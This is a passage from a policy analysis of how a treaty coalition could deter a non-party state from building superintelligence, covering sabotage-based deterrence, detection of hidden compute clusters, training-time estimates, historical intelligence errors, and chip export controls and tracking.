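Abecassis would move the line much further back, to making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers, as MIRI's draft treaties do with their 16-chip line. Outsiders can monitor such lines far more easily, but a threat to defend them is harder to believe. A government might risk war over an ASI it thought was a month away, but it is unlikely to do so over a cluster of 17 H100s, and a non-party would know this.

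### Seeing the threat, and daring to act on it

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with MAD. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can usually tell who launched it, and the victim's retaliation is nearly certain to be devastating. AI progress, by contrast, is gradual and partly hidden, the source of an AI-enabled attack may be hard to identify, and sabotage may fail. Even if sabotage succeeds, the owner can rebuild the data center or move the training elsewhere.

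Hendrycks and Khoja say that this objection judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation. They argue that a state can disrupt a project without anyone learning who did it, and that the risk deters the builder either way. They are right about attribution, at least for stopping the project, although a victim that blames the wrong country could retaliate against it. Their reply is weaker on reliability, because deterrence by denial needs sabotage that works, just as MAD needs missiles that work.

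Leaders will not risk a war over ASI unless they believe it would be decisive, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that they would be confident enough of this in time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them complacent about AI risk but also less inclined toward preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, and that many American analysts already understand the stakes. The complacency argument has also lost some force since world leaders called for restraint at the United Nations in September 2026, although calling for restraint is far short of being prepared to bomb another country.

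A rival could believe that another state's superintelligence would endanger it and still not sabotage the project, for fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. China might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms will change and governments will come to accept sabotage of a bid for dominance as self-defense. That would help a government justify the attack, but the state it attacked could still retaliate.

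American policy could also work against MAIM. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI, with commitments to specific responses such as sanctions. If the United States adopted this strategy, it would be trying to protect its own projects from the kind of attack MAIM depends on.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centers are poor guides to a rival's progress because better algorithms can matter as much. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than rival models. Progress may also come in bursts, across many laboratories at once, and the spying needed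 to follow it can itself cause a crisis.

Arnold worries about errors in both directions. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a push toward ASI, and attack. Or it might miss a new design and do nothing. Each government also knows that the other might attack out of fear, which gives it a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these dangers come from the race to ASI and would exist without MAIM, and that MAIM's inspections and agreed steps of escalation would reduce them. This seems a fair defense of those measures. But poor visibility also weakens the threat of sabotage, whatever its cause. A state has less to fear from building ASI if it doubts its rival can detect the project, and less to gain from stopping if it thinks its rival will wrongly detect one anyway.

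### Formal models and a rough probability

Game theorists have begun to model the race, often as one toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma that the United States and China play once. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. This resembles the tabletop exercises more than MAIM, because the states carry out sabotage instead of being deterred by the threat of it. However, MAIM relies on reputation and gradual escalation, which a single-round game cannot include.

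Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks whether fear of a global catastrophe would slow the race to AGI. A simplified version of the model shows why it might not. Suppose whoever deploys AGI first wins a prize *V*, but with probability *r* the AGI causes a catastrophe that costs every state *D*. Going first is worth (1 − *r*)*V* − *rD*. Going second is worth −*rD*, because the loser suffers the same catastrophe. The difference is (1 − *r*)*V*, which does not depend on *D*, so even an enormous catastrophe gives neither state a reason to wait.

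The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the states choose before the race begins. In that model, restraint can be stable if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of going first. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma has much the same logic. A threat of sabotage matters because a state that can stop its rival no longer has to assume that the rival will deploy.

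Tan considers two remedies. One is a private liability, a penalty that falls only on the state that deploys an unsafe system. In the two-player model, it has to reach 2*D*, twice one player's loss from the catastrophe. A wrecked data center is also a private loss, but a tiny one by comparison, so sabotage would have to work by taking away the prize. The other remedy is to share the prize with the runner-up, which makes going first less attractive without threatening anyone.

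Delaney estimates the probability of MAIM by breaking it into three claims, with the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China expects a lone American ASI to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States backs down. The combined probability is about 25%. These figures are one person's judgment, but they show how three fairly likely steps can be unlikely to all happen. The estimate also sets a low bar, since a six-month delay may fall well short of deterring a state from building ASI.

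The main participants in this debate write from the United States, so its claims about Beijing are largely American guesses. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If their skepticism is sincere, China might not recognize the danger that is supposed to provoke it. It might also see an American threat against its data centers as an attempt to hold back its economy. Abecassis therefore wants deterrence research to pay more attention to Chinese strategic culture and attitudes to risk.

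### The Threat of Sabotage regime

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario similar to MAIM, called Threat of Sabotage, in which countries keep AI at a low level everywhere by interfering with each other's projects or threatening to. It differs from MAIM mainly in its intended outcome. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that mutual vulnerability will let states develop AI more slowly and safely until they have a more stable arrangement. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, see Threat of Sabotage as a possible step toward an "Off Switch," their term for the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI everywhere.

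They think stability would depend on how well countries can see each other's projects, how easily they can sabotage them, and the breakout time, which is how long a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Governments could improve all three. They could allow monitoring, as the Treaty on Open Skies allowed reconnaissance flights, and they could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centers and chip factories, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

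This answers some of Abecassis's objections, because the states would stop well short of the danger rather than at its edge. It would also require much more of them, since agreeing to destroy their own data centers under foreign supervision is close to joining a treaty.

Barnett and Scher are not confident that the regime would last. A state learns from each act of sabotage how to defend itself, so saboteurs might run out of methods. Security at AI projects would also have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in foreign intelligence services. They rate the risk of war as high under this regime and low under a negotiated halt. Even if the United States and China stopped fearing each other, either might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

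### A non-party that cannot threaten back

Most of this theory assumes two great powers. Abecassis sets one-sided cases aside, and *Superintelligence Strategy* treats terrorists and other rogue actors separately, arguing that others must limit what these actors can do as well as deter them. A state outside a treaty would often fit neither category. It would have a functioning government and a large data center, but no way to attack the coalition's data centers.

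The threat of sabotage is easier to believe when it is one-sided. China has to consider American nuclear weapons before attacking a data center in the United States, whereas a coalition could attack a small state's only large cluster with less fear of retaliation. The coalition could also pool its members' intelligence and cut off replacement chips, which would raise *s* above what either great power could achieve against the other.

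A nuclear-armed non-party, however, could deter the attack, and if it had fallen behind in AI, it might even threaten the members' projects. Delaney observes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage others, since it has less hope of competing. Against such a state, the coalition would be back in something like the original MAIM, with all its problems.

The non-party's motives would change too. Under MAIM, each power races partly because it fears the other will build ASI first. If treaty members had really stopped, this fear would fade, but being the only state with ASI would be as attractive as ever, and there would be fewer competitors. So a halt should weaken the motive to race more for a government driven by fear than for one driven by ambition. Under a looser treaty that let members keep developing AI under audit, the non-party would still have good reason to fear being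 beaten to ASI.

A weak target also lacks the protection of mutual vulnerability, where each side has to worry about the consequences of a mistake because the other can attack too. If the target cannot strike back, the coalition risks little by acting on a false alarm, so it has less reason to check whether the alarm is real. This weakens deterrence, because a government that expects to be attacked whether or not it complies gains nothing by complying.

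Aambø's model shows how much depends on the coalition's voting rule. It concerns retaliation against an aggressor, not AI, but the choice has the same structure: members receive uncertain signals and vote on whether to act. Suppose a coalition has four members with equal votes. If a non-party is really building ASI, each member independently votes to strike with a probability of 90%. If the non-party is complying, each still has a 20% chance of a false alarm. These numbers are only for illustration, but the formulas are Aambø's:

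| Votes needed for a strike | Chance of striking a violator | Chance of striking a complier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | Over 99% | 59% | 41 points |
| 2 of 4 | Over 99% | 18% | 82 points |
| 3 of 4 | 95% | 3% | 92 points |
| 4 of 4 | 66% | Under 1% | 65 points |

The last column measures deterrence, because a government deciding whether to comply should care about how much safer compliance would make it. With these numbers, a majority of three does best. In Aambø's simulations of four-member coalitions, a majority also usually gives the best balance between credible threats and false alarms.

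MIRI's drafts are closest to the first row, because any member may begin a Protective Action without a vote. This makes the threat very credible, but a compliant state has to satisfy the most nervous member able to attack. The members' mistakes would not be independent, since allies share intelligence and persuade each other. There would therefore be fewer separate false alarms, but requiring a majority would also be less of a safeguard, because one bad report could convince everyone.

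### What a state would get for complying

A threat to attack a state if it builds ASI implies a promise not to attack it otherwise. MIRI's drafts include this promise only indirectly, through limits on Protective Actions. Members owe compliance with these limits to each other, and a non-party cannot enforce them.

A state outside the treaty would also want to know what the members might do later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States, if it acquired powerful AI first, could convince other countries that it would not use its advantage to destroy them. The options include diplomacy, writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI system's behavior, hardware that keeps AI systems from having certain capabilities, and limits on who may use the systems and for what. Delaney doubts that any such commitment would bind a dominant state, because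 nobody could enforce it. But he adds that such a state might still decide it would lose too much by crushing a rival, and might prefer to trade.

A coalition that had stopped short of ASI could do better by proving that it had stopped. Members could let a non-party's inspectors into their largest data centers in return for access to its cluster. Neither MIRI draft provides for this. The arrangement would be inconvenient, and members would worry about theft, but it would give a frightened government a reason to stop that doesn't depend on trust.

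Several critics of MAIM also favor inducements. Abecassis suggests combining threats with credible promises to share the benefits of AI, and Tan's prize-sharing has the same purpose. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. A non-party that mainly wanted medical research or economic growth might accept computing time in members' monitored data centers, but one that wanted dominance would not. A coalition would need to make an offer like this before it could tell which kind of government it was dealing with.

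Complying would still be risky for the state. If it opened its cluster to inspectors, it would show the coalition exactly what to attack, and if it surrendered its chips, it could not easily recover them if the coalition made further demands. The coalition could let the state keep the hardware under monitoring, which would make the deal easier to accept, but it would then need to notice quickly if the state expelled the inspectors and started training.

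## Could members find a hidden cluster, and how long would they have?

Treaty members would probably notice a very large cluster in a state that admitted no inspectors, but they could easily miss one with a thousand chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the threshold for detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts. They expect outsiders to detect most sites of that size if nobody tries to hide them. If a state does try to hide them, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

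Most research on this subject assumes that the suspect state has signed an agreement and must allow inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also covers methods that work without the state's consent, including remote sensing, energy monitoring, whistleblowers, and customs and financial records. Members would have few other ways to find a cluster in a state outside the treaty.

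### Following the chips

Sales records are a good place to start, because only a few companies make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. But owners may keep their chips anywhere, and the sites in Epoch AI's public catalog hold only about 15% of the chips.

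Smuggling makes the records less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its first method starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing. It then discounts for false allegations and scales the total up for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of gray-market dealers in China by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000.

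The two methods agree fairly well, but both rely on guesses about what went undetected. The export figure is based on the assumption that reporters and prosecutors had found about a quarter of the smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%. Estimates of a whole country's computing power have similar problems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent analyses that both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but says the figure is reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

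Officials can also be too skeptical. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* covered projects in Xinjiang that people familiar with American investigations had not heard of. Those people doubted that any organized network could supply more than 100,000 restricted chips to one country. The low end of Epoch AI's later estimate for all smuggling networks combined is about 211,000 chips. The Xinjiang projects may never have obtained their chips, but the officials seem to have underestimated how many could be smuggled.

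### Looking for the building

Members can search for clusters by satellite without the host state's permission. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts look for a large, flat-roofed hall, a substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling equipment with big circular fans. A similar building surrounded by truck bays is probably a warehouse. Repeated images also show the progress of construction, which sometimes differs from the schedule the company has announced. Satellite images don't show the number or type of chips inside.

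The main difficulty is recognizing a small site in commercial images, not paying for them. The images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so one pass over the whole United Arab Emirates would cost about $1.3 million at the lowest price and many times that at high resolution. Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10-megawatt threshold on a test of an image classifier that found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. They acknowledge that the test was very small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

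Cooling explains much of the drop. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building its size, whereas one with 1,000 can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or supermarket. There are also many more small sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A screening method that wrongly flagged 1% of 30,000 sites would produce 300 false suspects, and it might still miss the real cluster.

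Members could also detect a cluster by its power use and heat. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using infrared images to look for this heat, and checking suppliers' records and social media posts about construction. Electricity records would be more precise, but a utility in a non-party state could refuse to share them.

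Intercepted messages and human sources could reveal what a building is for, which a photograph can't. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, leaks and whistleblowers as highly feasible sources. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a secret network of tens of thousands of small sites would need so many technicians that somebody would report it. The argument is stronger in a state that has joined the treaty, where the technicians would know they were breaking the law. In a non-party state the work might be legal, and an employee would have to be alarmed enough by it to inform a foreign government.

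### How large could a hidden program be?

The most ambitious estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a scenario for a US-Chinese agreement in July 2026. Its *Plan A* estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project later. That implies a world stock of more than 100 million H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's figure of roughly 22 million at the end of 2025.

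| Source | What it estimates | H100-equivalents | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Size of a single site that could stay hidden | 10,000 to 100,000 | Not ruled out, but 100,000 would be difficult to hide |
| Epoch AI | All chips smuggled to China through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million (90% range) |
| AI Futures Project | All chips a Chinese program could divert before a future deal | 1.5 million | 0.1% to 1.4% of world computing power (80% range) |

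These figures measure different things. Smuggled chips went to many buyers, and a state that had diverted a million chips would still have to house and power them. The estimates for China may also be a poor guide to a smaller non-party, which would have fewer chips to divert and no chip industry of its own. AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

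### How long a training run takes

The time a training run needs is the number of operations divided by the speed of the cluster. Chips spend part of a run waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume half of an H100's peak of 990 trillion operations a second. A thousand H100s would then perform about 5 × 10^17 operations a second and reach 10^24 in about 2 million seconds, or 23 days. (The MIRI drafters' times are half as long, which corresponds to chips running at full 16-bit speed.)

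| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6.4 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 234 days |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| 1,000,000 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days |

The middle column gives the time needed to reach the drafts' legal limit on training compute, which is not a known danger point. According to Scher and colleagues' figures, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times that much compute.

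The right-hand column is closer to recent frontier training, but 10^26 FLOP is not a known threshold for danger either. Training Grok 4 took five times as much. If ASI needed 10^28 FLOP, a cluster of 100,000 chips would take more than six years. If it also needed several new ideas, nobody could use this kind of calculation to predict when it might arrive.

The AI Futures Project looks at a whole research program instead of a single run. It estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow AI-driven research about sixfold, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio held for a second tenfold cut, a covert project with 1% of the computing power of an open one would be about 36 times slower, with a range of 12 to 64. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's conclusion that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The blog's author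 contributed to the scenario, so the post isn't independent support.

Breakout time might be days or decades, depending on what the state is trying to do. A state that already had a dangerous method, perhaps through theft, would need only enough time to run it. A state that still had to invent the method would need much longer, so members would have time to investigate more carefully before acting.

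### What better algorithms do to these times

The MIRI drafters assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 after a little over four years. Training it on 10,000 chips would take 234 days today, 78 after one year, 26 after two, and 9 after three. Smaller clusters could also do the work, and those are harder to find. Barnett and Scher note that AI projects are visible now because frontier training needs many thousands of chips, and that this could change.

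The threefold figure is roughly the central estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024), which found that the computation needed fell by half about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. A hundredfold fall would take under three years at the fast end and nearly eight at the slow end. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a hidden project might gain less. It attributes most of the improvement since 2012 to changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. The current rate of software progress is still unsettled, and the AI Futures Project names it as the main source of uncertainty in its estimate of how much a computing shortage slows research.

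A treaty would affect the trend too, because members that banned research into better algorithms would publish less for outsiders to copy, though they couldn't withdraw what was already public. The AI Futures Project also suggests encouraging methods that work well only at large scale, since these would help legal projects but not small hidden ones.

### Time to respond

Governments can impose sanctions quickly. The UN Security Council sanctioned North Korea five days after the country's first nuclear test in October 2006. But sanctions take much longer to change what a government does. The Council first sanctioned Iran in December 2006, and Iran accepted interim limits on its nuclear program in November 2013. A large military operation can take months to prepare. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the American-led coalition took five and a half months to assemble its forces and begin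 the air war.

If 10^26 FLOP were the danger point, a cluster of 1,000 chips would give members several years for sanctions and talks. A cluster of 10,000 would leave time for a short negotiation or a military buildup, but probably not for sanctions to work. A cluster of 100,000 would leave about three weeks, enough for emergency talks or a strike on a site members had already studied. With a million chips, members would have time only to carry out a decision they had already made.

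Those times are counted from the start of training. If members discovered the training halfway through, they would have half as long to act, and they would need some of that time to agree on what they had found. Even a cluster of 10,000 chips would finish a training run at the treaty's limit in less than the five days the drafts give an accused member to explain itself.

Construction gives much more warning. A large site needs land, a power connection, cooling equipment and a delivery of chips, and most of this is visible from outside. Epoch AI catalogs planned data centers only once construction has started, but can still see two to three years ahead. The warning can be shorter, though. xAI says that in 2024 it turned an empty factory in Memphis into a cluster of 100,000 chips in about four months. Four months is still several times longer than the cluster would take to reach 10^26 FLOP.

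Members would therefore have the most time for diplomacy while the building was going up, when its purpose was least certain. If they waited for evidence of a forbidden training run, they might get it only a few days before the run finished, or afterward. This timing favors early offers and pressure, which members can withdraw if they turn out to be wrong, but it also tempts them to launch an early attack that they couldn't undo.

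### A building does not reveal its use

Clusters that answer chatbot questions, forecast the weather or train new models may have the same chips, cooling and power connections. War on the Rocks, a defense journal, points out that a single cluster can serve research, commerce, intelligence and military work. It can switch between these uses without any change visible to a satellite. Telephone exchanges, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also typically have the steady, round-the-clock power demand that distinguishes a data center from an office. Koopmanschap and Barten count 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone.

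Outsiders can still judge whether an explanation is plausible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. A data center with no customers, staffed by experts in training large models, would also look suspicious. But such evidence is circumstantial, and a government might have innocent reasons for secrecy, such as protecting military work unrelated to ASI. The surest check is to examine the chips and their records, which would require the owner to let inspectors in.

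### Al-Shifa and Iraq

On August 20, 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, with cruise missiles. American officials said the plant was linked to Osama bin Laden and to production of the nerve agent VX. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample, collected near the plant by a CIA agent, that reportedly contained a chemical used to make VX.

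The case soon weakened. Officials had said the plant made no commercial medicines, but it was one of Sudan's main suppliers of them. They also hadn't known that a Sudanese businessman, Salah Idris, had bought it a few months earlier. The United States froze his assets, then released them in 1999 after he sued. It also opposed Sudan's request for a UN investigation. President Clinton and his senior advisers continued to defend the decision, but the 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

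The soil sample, if genuine, was evidence of a substance with few innocent uses. AI chips have thousands of innocent uses, so a photograph of a data center, or even proof that it contained smuggled chips, would be weaker evidence of its owner's intentions. The mistake about the factory's owner would also be easy to repeat with data centers, because one company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may rent the computing time.

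American intelligence agencies made a much larger error about Iraq. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb examined the failure in 2005, and several of its findings apply to the search for a hidden cluster.

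One intelligence error about Iraq concerned equipment with more than one use. The CIA believed that Iraq had bought aluminum tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were better suited to conventional rockets. Another error concerned a defector, code-named Curveball, who made up a story about mobile laboratories for biological weapons. German intelligence controlled access to him, and American analysts relied heavily on his account without questioning him themselves. A treaty that offered asylum to informants would attract some honest and well-placed people, but it would also give others a reason to falsely report hidden data centers.

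The analysts also misread satellite images. They saw more tanker trucks at suspected chemical sites and concluded that Iraq was moving weapons. The commission found that the apparent increase may have been due to satellites photographing the sites more often. Members that suspected a non-party would also watch it more closely, and would need to distinguish new activity from older activity they had only just noticed.

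The analysts had some reason to fear missing a weapons program. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear program was much larger than anyone had realized. Having underestimated Iraq once, the agencies then interpreted ambiguous evidence in the most alarming way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that nuclear safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared sites, although other states discovered the programs, or their owners abandoned them, before they produced a weapon.

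In the months before the 2003 invasion, the best evidence about Iraq's weapons came from UN inspectors, who returned to the country in November 2002, made hundreds of visits and found no stockpiles. The invading governments didn't wait for them to finish. A coalition that suspected a closed country of hiding a data center would have no inspectors' reports to consult, and it would be even less willing to wait if it believed the training run would end within days.

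## How much can sanctions and chip denial achieve?

Chip denial and sanctions could achieve the most while a non-party is still acquiring hardware. A government waiting for its chips can't proceed without them, but one that already has 100,000 could finish a large training run before sanctions did it much harm. Similarly, the threat of sanctions has discouraged some governments from starting nuclear weapons programs, but sanctions have seldom ended a program already under way.

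### Measures short of force

An export ban on chips limits how large a cluster the non-party can build, and a ban on chipmaking equipment makes it harder for it to produce its own chips. Members can also withdraw maintenance. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China, and American equipment makers pulled engineers out of Chinese factories. Withdrawing maintenance works better against a chip factory than a data center, because a factory constantly needs specialized parts and expertise, while a data center's owner can keep spare chips and continue using its existing software.

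If the non-party rents chips in a member's data center, the member can close the account. Scher and colleagues also mention cutting off online access to existing AI models.

Financial sanctions work through banks. A foreign bank usually needs an account with a bank in New York to make payments in dollars, so the US government can shut a company out of much of world trade by forbidding American banks to handle its money. An asset freeze stops the target from using or selling its property abroad, though the target still owns it. Visa bans keep officials and engineers out of members' countries. They could backfire here, because members would probably like a non-party's best AI researchers to leave.

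Ordinary sanctions bind only the citizens and companies of the state that imposes them. Secondary sanctions penalize foreigners who trade with the target, usually by making them choose between the target and the American market. Treaty members could threaten secondary sanctions against the foreign firms that supplied a cluster's generators and cooling equipment, as well as the dealers who supplied its chips.

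### Why chips are a good target

A country under sanctions can usually still buy oil or machinery at a higher price, because most goods have many sellers, but AI chips have very few. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three factories can run the TSMC process behind most AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips also need. If those companies' governments cooperated, they could stop nearly all legal sales of AI chips.

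Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium, another scarce input that governments learned to track. They want governments to monitor shipments, keep inventories and add location features to chips, mainly to keep powerful AI from terrorists. Keeping chips from a state is harder, because a state can run its own smuggling network and protect the smugglers.

China is the main exception to the dependence on foreign suppliers. Huawei designs AI chips that Chinese factories make without ASML's best machines, though in limited numbers. If China stayed outside a treaty, chip denial would slow it but not stop it. If China joined, as MIRI's drafts assume, hardly any state still outside the treaty could make an AI chip.

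Denying new chips also does nothing about the ones a non-party already has. Under a treaty that bans large training runs, those chips still matter because members care about what the non-party can do, not how far behind it is. In a race, an old stock would soon count for little, since Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

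Suppose an unregistered cluster has 100,000 H100s and a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year. After five years without replacements, it would have about 59,000 left. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, those 59,000 could do what would have taken 14 million at the start. Failures would outweigh better algorithms only if algorithmic progress slowed to less than about 11% a year. An embargo on hardware therefore gains a limited amount of time unless research slows too.

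### Smuggled chips and rented ones

American export controls on China are the best test of chip denial so far. They have clearly limited what China could buy, but smugglers have evaded them on a large scale. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025.

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed reportedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it had imported. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, cites press reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware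 between 2022 and 2025. Nobody has shown that Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

If a few large middlemen handle most of the trade, members could disrupt it by stopping them. But large schemes may be easier to discover, so their share of known cases may be higher than their share of the trade. Customs records also suggest a large trade through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from there in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

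Dealers in China can sell export-controlled chips openly because Chinese law does not forbid it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for such chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. A treaty that included China could close that market, but a small state outside the treaty would need far fewer smuggled chips than China. A cluster of 10,000 H100s is about 1.5% of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers took into China.

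A company can also take its data to chips in another country. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives of training data, planning to build models in data centers there and bring them home. American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad until November 2026, although the Commerce Department now disputes that some earlier arrangements were legal.

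The new US rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide and covers changes of use after the sale. Existing data centers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned.

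The limit is about 760 H100s, or 47 times the threshold in MIRI's drafts. At half their peak speed, that many chips would take a month to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than eight years to reach 10^26. A customer could try to rent just under the limit at each of several data centers, but the rule counts them together if they operate as one.

The United States has also loosened its controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for direct sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. It caps shipments of each product at half the volume sold to American users. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit up to a million chips. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the United States might legally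 sell China more computing power than smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025.

The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the administration issued the November restrictions just as Trump was leaving to meet Xi. A non-party watching these changes could reasonably hope that an embargo against it would also weaken once treaty members wanted sales or a diplomatic favor.

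### Chips that report their location or need a license

Treaty members could use location checks to learn that a chip had gone missing. In the leading design, servers at known places send the chip a message and time its signed reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without copying the chip's secret key. If the chip never replies, it may be in a hidden cluster or just switched off.

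*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET at Georgetown University, concludes that a chip-tracking system is feasible at a significant cost. The system would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but the study warns of serious shortcomings and recommends following up leads with physical inspections. A state outside the treaty could refuse those inspections, so the system would be most useful for catching dealers before they ship more chips.

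The US Congress was still debating a requirement of this kind in mid-November 2026. A House committee had approved the Chip Security Act in March, and legislators were considering adding it to the annual defense bill. The committee's version would give the government up to a year to require that exported chips have some means of checking for diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the audits the bill lists as one option need only be "periodic", which could give an owner time to move chips before the auditors came.

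The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

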